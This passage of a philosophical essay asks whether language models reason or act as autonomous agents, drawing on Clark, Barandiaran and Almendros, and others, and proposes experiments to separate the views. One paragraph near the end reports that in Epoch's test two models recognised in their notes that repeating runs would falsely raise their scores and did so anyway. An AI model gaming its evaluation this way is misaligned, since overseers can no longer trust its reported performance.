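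Alternatively, tools and feedback may serve the functions of a body. An agent that edits a program and runs it can find that the change fails, much as someone who pushes a door can find it locked. The notebooks and written steps that extend a model also give it something to act on. Clark has reason to welcome this reading, because he saw the passive training of language models as the main obstacle to understanding. It also explains why models have improved most on tasks where a computer can detect their mistakes. Its weakness is that it can make "body" mean anything that supplies feedback. A living body also has to be kept alive, and an agent that fails a test faces no comparable threat.

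### Barandiaran and Almendros on agency

That difference is central to Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are autonomous agents. They set three conditions, which are easy to see in a bacterium swimming towards sugar:

- **Individuality.** The bacterium's own activity produces and maintains it. A language model isn't the product of what it does, and a conversation doesn't even directly affect it.
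- **Normativity.** Sugar is good for the bacterium because it needs sugar to survive. A language model doesn't generate its own goals or standards.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The bacterium is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and keeps them going. A language model fails this condition only in part.

They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which has no purposes of its own but can carry out tasks that have a purpose built into them. They think that dismissing such systems as mere statistics leaves people unprepared for what these systems can do.

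In Clark's terms, this suggests that a language model's proof is semantic good behaviour without reasons of the system's own. Another OpenAI proof passed Lean, but Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that this "doesn't give me any understanding". He also observed that the text explained routine steps at length and passed over the crucial one as if it were obvious. These observations may seem to support this view, but good mathematicians also write badly. A prover that abandons a step because it leaves a gap is also sensitive to a reason in the plain sense of Clark's definition.

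Whether a model is guided by a reason depends on how strictly one defines such guidance. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. If models have no beliefs, they can't meet this condition. Millière and Buckner also describe looser accounts, which require only that a system apply a general procedure whatever the subject. They cite a small transformer that learned to follow chains of assignments, such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b", by a method that didn't depend on the particular letters or numbers. Full-sized language models are less consistent. They can have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but what they have learned about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false. People make the same kind of mistake, so if it showed that models don't reason, it would also show that people don't.

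The case against autonomous agency is therefore stronger than the case against reasoning. A mathematician who proves a lemma chosen by a colleague is still reasoning, and the proof does not depend on whether her metabolism maintains her. Butlin has also proposed a lower standard for agency, under which a system is an agent if it learns to choose its outputs for what they help it achieve over several steps. Many systems built on language models seem to meet this standard. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept this but still deny that these systems are autonomous, since people set their goals.

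### Observations that would separate the readings

Developers could test whether models depend on borrowed embodiment by training one only on material that owes little to human experience, such as computer-generated proofs and programs, and then testing it on new mathematics. If it did as well as a model also trained on novels and cookery books, text written by embodied people would matter less than Noller supposes. The Othello network is a very small version of this experiment. It learned from random games, so its internal representation of the board didn't come from human players. But it could only continue lists of moves. A model trained without ordinary language might fail on problems that a person would solve with a familiar comparison.

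Another comparison could test whether tools and feedback substitute for a body. Developers could train several copies of a model on the same text, give some of them programming tools and a proof checker during training, and then take the tools away from half of those. If performance collapsed without the tools, the model would still be relying on them, as people rely on a pencil for long multiplication. If the copies that lost their tools still did better than those that never had any, the earlier feedback would have had a lasting effect, as Clark might say a childhood of handling objects has on an astronomer. If all the copies did equally well, feedback would not be substituting for a body, because the copies without it would have reasoned just as well.

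Robots allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a robot's movements and another on more text, using the same amount of computing for each. A body would matter to reasoning in general if the first copy did better on unfamiliar questions about causes in economics or medicine. If it did better only at predicting what happens to objects such as cups, it would have learned more about those objects without becoming better at reasoning in general.

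It is harder to test whether a system has reasons of its own. A useful first test would let an agent discover a flaw in its evidence that improves its score, when nobody appears to be checking. An agent guided by reasons should give up the conclusion that the flawed evidence supported. In Epoch's test, both models wrote in their working notes that repeating the runs would falsely raise their scores, and then repeated them anyway. That resembles the patients who could identify the bad decks but kept choosing from them. However, people who cheat usually know what they are doing too, and we don't conclude that they can't reason.

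Even an agent that always corrected itself would not satisfy Barandiaran and Almendros, because their conditions concern how a system maintains itself and where its standards come from, which task scores do not measure. To test whether reasoning requires these conditions, an engineer would have to build a system whose continued existence depended on its own activity and compare it with an otherwise similar system whose existence did not. If the two reasoned equally well, the conditions could still distinguish agents from tools, but they would not be necessary for reasoning.
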